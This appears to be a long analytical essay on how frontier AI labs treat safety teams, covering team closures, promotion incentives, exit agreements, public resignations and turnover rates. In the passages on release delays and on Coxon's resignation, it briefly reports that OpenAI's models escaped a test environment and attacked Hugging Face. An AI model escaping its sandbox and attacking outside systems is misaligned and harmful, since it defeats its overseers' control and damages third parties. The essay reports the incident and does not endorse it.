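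Leike's position wasn't so far from Altman and Brockman's, though. In a podcast interview soon after the team's launch, he said that the problem people need to solve is aligning the next generation of models, and that this is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. When he resigned, he wanted more effort on security, monitoring and preparedness for upcoming models, as well as on superalignment. Altman and Brockman also had testing and security on their list. The two sides seem to have disagreed more about how much to spend than about what to study.

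If a disagreement over method were the main cause, we would expect OpenAI to have given more compute to other safety work as it cut the team's. It hasn't published figures that show whether it did. On the available evidence, the most likely cause of the team's small share is that it was a low priority during a chip shortage, and Sutskever's loss of influence probably made things worse. The disagreement over method may well have decided what OpenAI did with the team after its leaders left.

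### Where the members went

The members' next jobs help show whether they objected to the work or to OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to lead a team working on much the same problems, including how weak supervisors can train stronger models and how to automate alignment research. Several other former members went to Anthropic too.

Leike's move is close to a controlled comparison because he kept doing the same type of research at a different company. A dislike of alignment work can't explain the move, and neither can a refusal to work for a firm that builds frontier models. The remaining explanations are differences between the two employers, such as compute, leadership support, trust and pay. Leike complained about compute and the leadership's priorities, and said he had picked OpenAI because it seemed the best place for the research. His reasons for joining and leaving are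 consistent, which makes his explanation more believable. How much money he gave up or gained isn't public, so his move doesn't show how much money any of these differences was worth to him.

Sutskever started a company, Safe Superintelligence. When a lawyer asked him under oath why he had left OpenAI, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, whose purpose was "a new and different kind of research". He didn't mention chips or safety. He had also lost his role at OpenAI, so he had little reason to stay. His departure is poor evidence about the team's working conditions, because by the time he left he hadn't worked there for six months.

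Saunders told the Senate that he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves, and that the incentives to move fast affect the whole industry. He asked for outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers. Someone with his view would gain little by moving to another lab, as Leike did, because that lab would face the same pressures.

Schulman's account is more favourable to OpenAI. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, three months after taking over part of the team's agenda, to concentrate on alignment. But he said he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. As a cofounder, he may have found it easier to get support than Leike's team did, and he may have wanted to leave on good terms.

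The choices of most of the roughly 25 people OpenAI reassigned are harder to interpret. They may have stayed because they agreed with the reorganisation, liked their new team, or had equity they couldn't afford to risk. OpenAI hasn't published where they went, so outsiders can't tell how many moved to other alignment work and how many to product work.

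## How do status, promotion and leadership support differ between the teams?

OpenAI's Superalignment team had famous leaders and a public pledge of compute, but it still lost disputes over chips. Other AI researchers admired its members, but the executives who set the company's budgets didn't back them. A researcher comparing two offers has to judge peer respect, executive support and career prospects separately.

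Status depends on whose work a company celebrates and whose objections change decisions. Promotion depends on what managers reward in performance reviews. Leadership support means that someone powerful defends the team's budget and will delay a release if the team finds a problem. A team can have one of these without the others. For example, a safety group backed by a cofounder may keep its budget for years while product engineers ignore its advice.

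Public evidence is strongest on leadership support, because a company can't easily hide that it closed a team or lost the team's head. The evidence on status is anecdotal and comes mostly from people who left unhappy, and there is almost none on promotion. Most of the evidence on all three comes from OpenAI, because the Musk trial and steady departures have revealed more about its internal workings than the public knows about other labs. Safety staff at those labs may be treated better or worse than at OpenAI.

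### Whose work the labs celebrate

Model launches are a lab's biggest public events, and capabilities teams supply most of what is new in them. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o after squeezing safety testing into about a week. Staff complained anonymously to The Washington Post, and The Verge's *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns* repeated one employee's claim that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Parties have to be booked in advance, so this isn't very damning, and OpenAI said it had cut no corners. But an evaluator who expects the party to go ahead whatever the tests find will probably conclude that the launch date matters more than the tests.

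Leaders also affect a team's status by how they talk about its work. Tech Brew reports that Altman told The New Yorker his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety. He promised only that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The New Yorker also reported that the little compute the Superalignment team got came from the company's oldest hardware.

Musk sued OpenAI partly over safety, yet at the trial he faced questions about having called its safety team "jackasses", according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. The remark is more relevant to someone considering a safety job at xAI, which he runs, than one at OpenAI.

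Safety researchers may have higher status outside the company because labs let them publish more. A good interpretability paper can make its author known across the field, while a colleague who finds a cheaper way to pretrain a model may not be allowed to publish it. Inside the company, the pretraining result probably earns more respect because everyone else's work depends on it. Researchers could therefore rank the same two teams differently, depending on whether they care more about their reputation inside or outside the company.

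There is a little evidence on who feels able to object. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives on AGI readiness until October 2024, wrote in his parting message to staff that some colleagues were sad to lose him because he had been willing to raise concerns. They seemed to believe that only certain people could safely do so, but he thought they overestimated how much speaking up would hurt them.

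OpenAI staff had some grounds for caution about criticising the company. Sam Altman had once criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI, as Fortune recalled when Miles Brundage left. If junior staff think objecting is risky, a safety team's influence depends on a few senior people and shrinks whenever one of them resigns.

### What performance reviews reward

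No frontier lab seems to publish its promotion criteria or how often people on each team are promoted. Former employees have written about compute, honesty and safety culture, but hardly ever about their performance reviews. So people outside the labs can't tell whether promotion takes longer on a safety team.

Safety researchers may find it harder to make a case for promotion, because their best result is often that something didn't happen. A capabilities researcher can point to a training method that raised a coding score by four points, and to the date the model shipped.

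Suppose a researcher's work either cut the chance of a serious incident from 4% a year to 2% or did nothing, and their manager thinks the two are equally likely. After a year without an incident, the manager should raise the chance that the work succeeded from 50% to only about 50.5%, because a quiet year was very likely either way. It would take 34 quiet years to raise it to two thirds.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. The employer may do better to weaken the incentives or give the hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A lab could follow that advice by having a separate safety team whose members don't compete with capabilities staff for the same bonuses.

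Some safety work is much easier to measure than the rest. Safeguards researchers can report how many attacks their filters stop and how many harmless requests they wrongly block. Monitoring results are more ambiguous, because a drop in alerts about a lab's coding agents may mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor is missing more. For research on controlling AI much smarter than today's, managers have little to count except papers. Researchers who want to advance therefore have a reason to choose safety work that is easier to measure, even if they think other safety work matters more.

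Anthropic's interpretability team shifted to projects that should produce useful results within 18 months, though the change may not have been related to career incentives. Lindsey said the team shifted because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working well enough to build on. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

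The decision makes sense for people who expect very powerful AI soon, since a full theory of neural networks would be little use if it arrived too late. It also makes the team's work easier to credit in a review, because a manager can see whether anyone is using a monitor. A researcher who joined to do basic science now has to defend it against projects with nearer deadlines. Lindsey presents the decision as the team's own judgment, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders have become less patient with safety research.

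Companies can reward staff for preventing problems. After several serious security breaches, Microsoft told its staff in August 2024 that security would count in everyone's performance reviews. Its managers can't observe attacks that never happened, so they have to assess the work people did to prevent them. A frontier lab could likewise count safety in everyone's reviews, including those of pretraining and product staff, but none seems to have announced such a policy.

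Closing a team probably also hurts its members' chances of promotion, because managers argue for their own people to be promoted, and a researcher who has to change teams starts again with a manager who hasn't seen their earlier work.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI's main safety teams at the end of 2023 were Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, which assessed the dangers of the company's models. Another group, later called AGI Readiness, worked on policy. Safety Systems is the only one of the four that everyone agrees has survived.

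| Team | End | Where the staff went | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Other research teams | Both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | The chief economist's group and other teams | Resigned |
| Mission Alignment | By February 2026 | Other teams | Became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness | July 2026 (OpenAI denies this) | Existing teams, by type of risk | Moved to the risks of self-improving AI |

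In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving AGI Readiness. He no longer had time for the research he thought most important, and the company's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and knew that people discount policy advice from AI company employees. Finally, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

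Brundage also wrote in his post that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He still thought most people with the chance to work at OpenAI should take it. He believed policy research was better done outside a lab more often than safety and security research was.

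Brundage's reasons for leaving are much milder than Leike's complaints about priorities and chips. The publishing limits probably matter more for policy researchers than for technical ones, since policy papers are often about what governments should require of companies like OpenAI. Some readers suspected that Brundage stopped giving advice because nobody was taking it. His post doesn't settle this, and someone who hopes to keep influencing a company has a reason to leave it politely.

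OpenAI moved the group's economists to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread the other staff across the company. Rosie Campbell, a team member who had joined OpenAI in 2021, described the closure in the Musk trial. OpenAI let people look for other jobs inside the company, but she left because she couldn't find one that let her do the work she wanted to do, according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is a rare public example of a safety researcher leaving because a reorganisation had removed their kind of work.

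According to TechCrunch, Campbell testified that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, but that the company later became "more like a product-focused organization". She also worried that the directors who joined the board after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that the company probably needed a lot of money and that commercial AI products need a lot of compute, though she said compute was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also conceded that she had rated OpenAI's approach above xAI's and had backed Altman's return in 2023. She explained that she had feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted less on safety.

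Musk's side called Campbell as a witness and she had lost her team, so she isn't neutral, but her concessions make the rest of her testimony easier to believe. Growth may also explain the change she noticed. OpenAI went from about 770 employees to 1,700 in the year after the board crisis, and many of the new people presumably came to build products, so conversations about safety could have become rarer without anyone valuing safety less. Either way, the office would feel different to a researcher who wants colleagues with the same concerns.

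Mission Alignment, which took over some of AGI Readiness's projects, lasted about 16 months. Altman announced in September 2024 that Josh Achiam would lead it. Platformer reported that by February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the members were doing similar work but couldn't say on which teams.

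The team's name makes the closure sound worse for alignment research than it was. Mission Alignment mostly explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, according to Data Phoenix, and also looked at whether the company's operations were consistent with it. The closure probably meant little to someone who trains models to follow instructions. It meant more to people with Campbell's interests, because the team that had inherited some of their work had now closed too.

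Achiam's new job as chief futurist involved thinking about AI's side effects on society, the economy and national security, according to *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*. He gained a grander title but lost his team, an example of status without the other kinds of support. He had left OpenAI by August.

The best evidence that OpenAI's leadership does support safety work is its search for a head of Preparedness. It advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Hiring from the rival best known for worrying about catastrophic risk suggests that OpenAI cares about it too.

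About five months later, OpenAI split up his team, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Senior staff on existing teams took over biological risk and cyber risk, and Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said the research leaders for each area reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, a different person is responsible for each type of risk, so the disagreement is mostly about whether those people are still a team.

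Preparedness had already had several leaders. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covers the exit of a later one. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Someone who joined Preparedness at the start of 2024 and stayed would have had at least three heads in two and a half years. Each new head might have different priorities, so a promise about compute or headcount made at the interview would be less reliable than it sounded.

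Technical alignment has since recovered at OpenAI. Throughout 2026 the company was hiring for alignment, oversight, misalignment and self-improvement safety. It hasn't replaced the groups whose job was to judge whether it was ready for what it was building. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders value research that makes models behave better more than they value internal critics, although a handful of closures over two years is a small sample.

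### Who can delay a release

A safety team learns how much leadership supports it when it finds a problem just before a launch. At OpenAI, the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models before release. Campbell testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. She thought the model posed little danger but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Murati testified that Altman misled her about another model's review, a more serious claim because it concerns the chief executive's own conduct.

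OpenAI's more recent record is better. In early August 2026 it slowed the release of its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company calls critical, The Next Web reported. Weeks earlier, news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made the August decision to delay the release, so it's unclear how much power its safety staff have. They may have forced the delay over product managers' objections, which would show real power. Or executives may have ordered it to avoid another embarrassing incident, in which case they may have listened to safety staff for only a month. The delay came after the reported breakup of Preparedness, so a lab can evidently slow a release without a separate team for catastrophic risk.

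Anthropic appoints an officer to oversee its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. Under the version of the policy then in force, he and the chief executive decided whether the company had adequate safeguards for a model. Kaplan has enough standing to stop a launch, but he is also responsible for much of the research that produces the models, so he would be judging his own department's work.

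Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by cofounder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. A separate council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews projects. Legg's position as a cofounder gives his council's recommendations influence, but they aren't vetoes. No frontier lab seems to have published a case in which safety staff stopped a release that the chief executive wanted.

### Where safety leaders sit at other labs

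When Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 to lead alignment work, TechCrunch reported that he would work under Kaplan, the company's top scientist. OpenAI's safety teams now similarly report to a research executive. Observers mostly treated OpenAI's change as a demotion for safety and Anthropic's arrangement as normal. They may be right, because Anthropic's founders talk about AI risk a great deal and OpenAI has a history of closing teams. But the reporting lines are so similar that a candidate should ask what the person at the top thinks about safety research.

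Google DeepMind's safety leadership looks the most stable of the large labs. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described a safety organisation led by Anca Dragan, with Legg as the executive sponsor of its long-term work. It included the researchers studying risks from future AI and the people who did safety training for Gemini, the company's current models. The long-term group grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. These figures come from the team itself and are now two years old, but the growth is fairly good evidence that someone was securing budget for the group.

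Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. xAI is the clearest case of low support. It reportedly has only two or three safety staff, so a new recruit would have hardly any colleagues, let alone a senior one to defend the team's budget.

### Separate teams or embedded staff

The Next Web gives the main argument for placing safety staff inside the teams that build models. A company can end up filing warnings with a central safety group without acting on them, and the group's members may not know the models as well as the engineers who trained them. Embedded staff are present when the engineers make decisions, and probably have more status with them because they help to ship the product.

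Splitting up the work makes it harder for anyone to see the total risk. Suppose five teams each assess one danger, such as bioweapons or hacking, and each approves a model because its own danger has only a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10%. A company that would never knowingly accept a 10% risk could release the model because nobody was responsible for adding up the risks.

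Embedded staff also answer to managers who have launch dates to meet. NASA had this problem with the space shuttle. After Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven crew members, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority, with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. The comparison has limits because NASA's engineers had written requirements to enforce, while AI evaluators are still working out how to measure the dangers and need to be close to the models to do so.

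The better arrangement probably depends on the job. A researcher developing a training method that makes models more honest gains a lot from working inside a post-training team, but one deciding whether a model is safe to release needs a budget and a manager that don't depend on the release.

An executive can close a separate safety team in a single decision, as happened at OpenAI. A researcher embedded in a product team is less likely to lose their job that way, but their manager can gradually move them onto ordinary product work without an announcement, and nobody outside the company would notice.

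The US government is now asking for dedicated safety teams. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement follows voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Four weeks is too short to recruit a new team, though a company could rename an existing group. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could probably meet the requirement with existing staff, so SpaceX and Nvidia may have to change the most.

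Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could help safety researchers if they require a protected budget or a reporting line that bypasses product managers, and if the auditors check compliance. Superalignment would have met a standard that only required a team to exist, even while its requests for chips were repeatedly turned down.

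## What do public resignations show about the choice?

When a lab closes a team or stops supporting its work, some of the researchers leave, and a few explain why in public. Their posts, essays and interviews are outsiders' most direct evidence about motives. But most of these researchers explain why they left a company, and almost none explain how they chose between a safety team and a capabilities team. Those who speak publicly are also unrepresentative of those who leave.

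### Who left, and what they left

The table covers six cases. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment, also resigned publicly, as did Miles Brundage, who left to do policy research outside the labs.

| Who | Job and date of leaving | Stated reason | What came next | What they left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Research and policy leaders at OpenAI, 2020–21 | A different view of how to build AI safely | Started Anthropic | The lab |
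| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would handle AGI responsibly | Forecasting at the AI Futures Project | The lab |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic, February 2026 | A world "in peril", and the difficulty of acting on one's values | Planned a poetry degree | Safety work and the industry |
| Zoë Hitzig | Economist at OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Harvard fellowship and writing | The industry |
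| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic, August 2026 | Competition makes every lab underinvest in safety | The evaluation group METR | The lab |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, September 2026 | The race to build self-improving AI | Public advocacy | Capabilities work and the industry |

Nobody in the table moved between capabilities and safety teams. People who switch usually stay at the company and have no reason to announce it.

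Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started their company in 2021, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Not all of them were safety researchers in the usual sense. Dario Amodei had co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several of the others had worked on those models. At Anthropic they continued to do both safety and capabilities work, under their own management. Amodei has since said in interviews that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. The founders' shares are now worth billions, so leaving turned out to serve both their convictions and their financial interests, though joining a start-up with no product was risky in 2021.

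Benton's case is the easiest to classify. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says that the consequences of falling behind push every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that his complaint isn't about any one company. He moved to METR and stayed in safety work, so his objection must be to doing that work as a lab employee.

Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since its launch a year earlier, posted his resignation letter on 9 February 2026. According to The American Bazaar, he wrote that the danger came from "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as from AI and bioweapons, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Pring (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”* that he planned to study poetry. He may simply have wanted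 a different life, so his letter is weak evidence about safety and capabilities teams at Anthropic.

Hitzig resigned the same week over OpenAI's tests of advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. Users tell the chatbot about their health and relationships, and she feared that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to exploit that information. She did not write about extinction or a lack of chips. News stories often grouped her with Sharma as AI researchers quitting with warnings, which made their unrelated complaints look like a trend.

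### Why Coxon didn't transfer

Coxon is the most useful case because he worked on capabilities, feared extinction, and considered moving to a safety team before he resigned.

Jacob Coxon is a British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency and specialised in pretraining. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, he noticed members of OpenAI's safety team leaving but wasn't alarmed at first. He assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary.

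In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks, but he stayed in pretraining. His moral views seem to have influenced his choice of lab but had no visible effect on his choice of team. Anyone who classified him by team that summer would have concluded that he didn't worry much about the risks.

Coxon's confidence in that arrangement lasted about four months. In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August METR reported that the attack was worse than people had understood. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers, briefly considered safety work, and on 8 September announced his resignation in a thread on X. He explained that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

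Either a transfer or a resignation would have taken him off pretraining. If he mainly wanted to stop making models more capable, a transfer would have been enough, and he would have kept his salary and shares. He must have seen some other drawback to staying or benefit to leaving.

In his thread, he accused OpenAI's staff of not having absorbed the stakes. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him criticizing Anthropic's people for understanding the stakes and racing anyway, because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. If the danger comes from the race, a better safety team at one of the racing companies doesn't remove it, and may make the company look responsible enough to continue. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work at both labs was inadequate to the pressure it was under,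 though he didn't call it fake.

Conviction therefore counted against both jobs at Anthropic for him, presumably more so in pretraining, and no safety job there could have changed that. Changing labs again wouldn't have helped, because he had already tried OpenAI and by September had concluded that no company could be trusted with this technology.

Coxon may also have had a practical reason to leave rather than join a safety team. He was good at pretraining but had no known record in alignment, so he would have started there as a junior recruit. If Anthropic had 200 safety researchers, he would have increased their number by half a percent, and their output probably by less. Outside the company, he could say publicly what he thought and call for governments to act. He ended his thread by urging other researchers to do the same.

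Coxon's resignation turned out to have far more influence than a year of beginner's alignment research could have had. Within five days, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The Speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI in October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). But he couldn't have counted on any of this, because his account had fewer than a hundred followers. He did expect some attention, since he had spoken to The Wall Street Journal in advance.

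Friends also influenced his decision. Kokotajlo, whom he knew from OpenAI, urged him towards it on a walk through the Berkeley campus. Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team less than two weeks earlier, was an old teammate from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A worried pretraining researcher without such friends might have transferred or done nothing.

### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity had vested (become his to keep), as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Staff equity starts to vest at six months. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

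The value of his shares isn't public, but suppose he was due $1 million of equity a year. If he had waited until November, he would have kept about $500,000 of it and could still have published the same thread. The $500,000 would measure how much he wanted to leave in September rather than November, or how much he valued being able to say he held no Anthropic shares. To measure how strongly he preferred unemployment to a safety job, we'd have to add the salary and all the later equity he would have earned on the safety team, then subtract whatever he earns elsewhere.

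He also still has equity in OpenAI, so he could afford to leave more easily than someone in their first job. Mills contrasts him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. His sacrifice makes his sincerity more believable but doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

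### Why Hubinger stayed

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. The day after the resignation, he wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He also said he believed it was trying its best, and he stayed at Anthropic.

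Stanciuc interprets the two men's decisions as opposite responses to the argument that a careful lab should stay at the frontier because a less careful one would take its place. This fits what Coxon wrote, but it's partly a guess about Hubinger, whose post didn't explain his reasons that way.

Suppose both men think the risk of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. One believes it would be 13% if Anthropic dropped out, because the remaining labs would be less careful. The other believes it would be 8%, because the race would slow down. They would give the same estimate but draw opposite conclusions about working at Anthropic. A survey that asked researchers only for their probability of catastrophe would miss this disagreement.

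Their jobs also differed in ways unrelated to their beliefs. Hubinger already works on the problem he fears, while Coxon's work was adding to what he feared. As the head of a group, Hubinger would also be harder to replace than a new recruit. He has been at Anthropic for years, so he probably has many more shares at stake, which gives him more reason to stay but also makes it easier for him to leave. A better comparison would be a pretraining researcher at Anthropic who shares Coxon's fears and kept working, but such people rarely publish their reasons.

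Most researchers who worry about AI probably don't quit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and some signatories may have been only mildly concerned. Still, they outnumber the staff who have left with a public warning by hundreds to one.

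Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. If he's right, concern rises with rank among people who stay. Some senior staff may stay because they think their influence is worth more inside the company, and senior staff also tend to have more equity.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Public statements that former OpenAI employees made before May 2024 are an unreliable guide to what they thought. Vox reported that month that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, which is normally theirs to keep.

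Kokotajlo refused to give up his freedom to criticise OpenAI, risking equity that the New York Times put at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He apparently expected to lose the money, so he valued that freedom at $1.7 million or more. Few other cases put a dollar figure on a researcher's convictions. His choice doesn't show how he would have weighed a safety job against a capabilities job, because he had already left.

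People who signed the agreements may have had no criticism to make, or may have had plenty and kept quiet for the money. The agreements also silenced some people more than others. A researcher with $100,000 in vested shares had far less to lose by speaking up than one with $5 million. Early critics were therefore likely to be people who had worked there briefly or cared unusually little about money, while longer-serving staff, who knew more, were the most likely to say nothing.

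Altman said on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some signed by him, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' shares. Within days OpenAI wrote to former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Under those terms, Kokotajlo could keep his shares.

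Former employees still had some reason for caution. OpenAI is private, so staff could turn shares into cash mainly in sales that the company organised, and it had been able to decide who took part. In June 2024, it said current and former employees would have equal access to these sales.

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had never tied vested equity to silence. He said it had routinely included promises not to criticise the company in its severance agreements, but was now removing them and wouldn't enforce existing ones against people raising safety concerns.

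A California law in force since January 2026 goes further, barring large AI developers from preventing certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which includes many safety researchers but probably not someone like Coxon.

As a result, the number of public warnings can't be compared across years. There were more critical resignations after May 2024 than before, and some of the increase must be because people were free to say what earlier leavers had kept to themselves.

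### Who speaks and who gets heard

Researchers who are happy with their choice of safety or capabilities work rarely write about it. When they do, readers discount what they say as loyalty or marketing. So the public record leaves out most of the people who made the choice.

Safety staff also have more reason to speak out than capabilities staff. Warning about danger is close to their job, and many of their possible future employers, including evaluators, charities and government institutes, will think better of them for it. A pretraining researcher who leaves for a rival lab has little to gain by criticising the industry.

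Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab in a year, 20 from safety teams and 80 from capabilities teams. If a quarter of the safety researchers and one in 40 of the capabilities researchers publicly explain why they left, there will be five public resignations from safety and two from capabilities. A newspaper reader would think most of the departures were from safety teams, when only a fifth were.

Editors and readers then choose which statements get attention. According to paddo, Coxon's announcement had about 169 million views by 13 September, against about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that people had said the same thing as Coxon before in some form.

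There are two main explanations for Coxon's reach. Paddo credits the senior colleagues who confirmed his account while still employed, which made it closer to a disclosure than one man's claim. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts more weight on timing. The Hugging Face attack had already made people nervous, so readers were ready to be frightened by an ordinary resignation. Lambert also describes ordinary media planning, with an exclusive for The Wall Street Journal, probable requests to advocacy groups to spread the thread, and a Joe Rogan interview with Kokotajlo that came out the same day. He thinks Coxon was sincere and nobody expected the result.

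Both explanations could be true, and under either one, audience size depended on things other than how well informed the speaker was. Leike had led a team for years and was describing what had happened to it. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on something else. Leike's account, which got six million views, is the better evidence of how safety teams are treated.

Established publications want a named person, a famous company and a clear moral conflict. Hitzig's essay in The New York Times had all three, and David Robinson of OpenAI wrote for The Atlantic in October 2026. These publications wouldn't commission an essay from a researcher who left because their experiments kept waiting for chips or because the commute was too long.

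Journalists can also fit a departure into a story after the fact. The profile of Coxon links Sharma's warning to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April, two months after Sharma left. He may have known about it from the inside, but his letter was about the state of the world in general.

### How many exits would happen anyway

Even an unbiased list of departures would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people would have left in an ordinary year. AI researchers get many job offers, and some leave for a better one, while others leave because of family, visas or boredom.

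If each member of a 25-person safety team has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, five people will leave on average, but there is about an 11% chance that eight or more will. A headline that a third of a safety team had quit in a year would sound alarming, but it could describe an ordinary team in a slightly unlucky year.

If the large labs had ten teams like this between them, the chance that at least one lost eight or more people in a given year would be much higher than for a single team, at about two in three. Reporters would write about the teams that lost that many people and ignore the rest.

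The example depends heavily on the 20%, so real turnover figures matter. The best-known come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers mostly through public data. Its 2025 report on technology hiring estimated what share of employees were still at each company two years after joining. The table converts these estimates into yearly turnover rates, assuming that people are equally likely to leave in each year, and repeats the calculation for a team of 25.

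| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly turnover | Eight or more exits from a team of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | One year in 300 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | One year in 170 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | One year in 15 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | One year in 9 |

The same eight departures would be unremarkable at Meta and very surprising at Anthropic. But these rates cover whole companies, including salespeople and recruiters, and researchers may leave more or less often. Online profiles also go out of date. SignalFire invests in technology companies and uses reports like this to advertise its data, although it has no obvious reason to favour one of the four. The figures are from 2025, and the companies' workforces were much larger in 2026.

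High retention doesn't show that people are happy with their team. Anthropic's shares have risen greatly in value, so employees waiting for equity to vest have a strong reason to stay whatever they think of the work. SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That may be partly because they preferred Anthropic's culture and partly because the company was growing so fast that it had many jobs to offer.

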